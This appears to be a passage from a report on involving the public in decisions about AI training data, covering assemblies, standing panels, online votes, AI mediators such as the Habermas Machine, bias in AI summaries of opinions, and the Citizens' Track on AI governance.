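Speed is a harder problem than cost. The average assembly in the OECD's review took almost a year, during which a large AI company might release several models. NHS England committed to public engagement in June 2022 but did not hold its first deliberation until May 2024. It had planned to cover new uses of data, such as AI, by February 2025, yet none of its four rounds has dealt mainly with training AI models. Some of this delay came from public procurement, which a private company could avoid. But participants also need time to learn, and many have jobs and children. It is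 more practical to ask them for general rules in advance, such as when to exclude data from health forums, than to convene them each time a company finds a new source of data.

### Standing panels, representatives and online votes

A standing panel can save much of this time because its members already know the subject. If the company kept a panel of 60 people and called 15 of them for each major decision, it could get an answer within a few weeks. However, members may gradually adopt the company's point of view. Replacing a third of them every year would reduce this risk, but the newcomers would need training.

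Delegated representatives are faster still. A few people chosen by patient groups could sign confidentiality agreements, read contracts and attend weekly meetings. But most patients will never have heard of them. Representatives also need their own staff, which Oakland's privacy commissioners lacked.

Online voting, as in Collective Constitutional AI, is cheaper but leaves out most of the discussion. A vote would suit a simple choice, such as whether a dataset should include private messages. It would work less well for a filter whose effects most voters had never considered.

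Software can also extend a small number of human judgements to a large dataset. In another part of Mushkani's thesis, Montréal residents rated pictures of streets, and a model trained on their ratings predicted how people would judge streets in about 45,000 images. Forum members could label 2,000 posts as acceptable or unacceptable to use as training data, and a classifier could sort the rest. The classifier would be least reliable on posts unlike any they had labelled, so members would need to check a sample of its decisions and be able to correct its mistakes.

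### What AI mediators preserve and distort

The time needed to read contributions also limits large deliberations. If 10,000 people each wrote 100 words about a dataset, one person would need about 70 hours to read everything. AI systems can read it in minutes, so several research groups have tested them as summarisers and mediators. These tests have mostly used general political or social questions, so their results apply to data decisions only by analogy.

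Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known mediator, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion. A language model drafts possible group statements (32, for example), and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows participants the winning statements. Participants rank these and criticise the winner, which the system revises using their criticisms. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

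Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead is modest, but the system took seconds rather than minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. Tessler and colleagues point out that an organiser could change the counting rule to favour minorities further. This flexibility is useful, but it gives considerable power to whoever chooses the rule.

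Ordinary AI summaries seem to have the opposite bias. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing Americans' opinions on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. On an open question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. Randomly chosen groups of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps were probably not due to chance.

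The gap of 0.08 is larger than the 0.07 difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. Summary quality stopped improving once a model was given about 100 opinions, which is a poor sign for consultations with thousands of contributors. The paper's introduction lists bias from the order of the opinions among its findings, but the test showed no meaningful effect. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The scoring model's scores were also imperfect, with a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings.

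A summary can be unfair even if everything in it is true. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias in AI summaries of debates came mainly from omitting speakers' points rather than misrepresenting them. Summarising in stages reduced the bias linked to a speech's position in the debate, but differences between parties and between languages persisted. AI summaries of a consultation about a multilingual dataset could therefore omit objections from speakers of smaller languages, who may have the most reason to object. Contributors should be able to check how their comments were summarised, and staff should read a random sample of the original comments.

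The Habermas Machine's better treatment of minorities may come from predicting each person's ranking and then letting people criticise the result, which ordinary summarisers do not do. But *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the scholar Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus, as the Habermas Machine does, may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. If forum members split evenly over whether to sell their posts, a statement that everyone can accept might say only that privacy matters. The company would learn more from two clear statements, one giving each side's reasons.

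AI tools can also make people feel heard without giving them more influence. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises and cites residents' comments from council meetings. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who agreed that their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%. They did not become more likely to think that public comments affect what councils decide, which was sensible because the tool had only made the comments easier to read. A company that measured success by participants' satisfaction could mistake such a result for real influence. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which generally favours AI assistance, recommends evaluating the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

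Even with a perfect mediator, participants would still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) notes this burden and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This could include people who have no time for meetings. But a representative that learned a patient's views before the discussion can only estimate how the evidence would have changed those views. There is also a conflict of interest if a company's own model represents patients in discussions about whether the company may use their data.

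### Connecting local assemblies to global governance

Some campaigners want to bring the results of many local discussions to the international bodies that discuss AI. The main effort is the Citizens' Track on AI, which grew out of meetings alongside the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Its supporters launched it in Geneva on 7 July, during the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They took the idea partly from climate policy, where a global citizens' track began at the COP30 summit in 2025.

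The Track's organisers have considered three formats: short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. This variety could reach people who would never join a national assembly, but it would make the results harder to combine. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks international bodies to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. Funders would pay for the assemblies and the organisations that connect them.

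The Citizens' Track on AI so far has no formal authority over governments or companies. Its interim secretariat, Connected by Data, can help people hold discussions but cannot make anyone respond to them. In May 2026 the Track was still raising money and working out its own governance, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026). Its website lists about 30 supporting organisations, and in September the Track was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

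The UN Dialogue has little power to give an assembly. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its official purpose, which is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, and produced a summary by its co-chairs. The summary does not oblige a company to change a dataset. If the Dialogue created a docking point, an assembly's advice would have to pass from the UN to a national government and then into law before it could bind a developer.

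In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make its conclusions harder to dismiss as the work of a company or a powerful state. But the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions, and governments with large AI industries would have the most to lose by agreeing.
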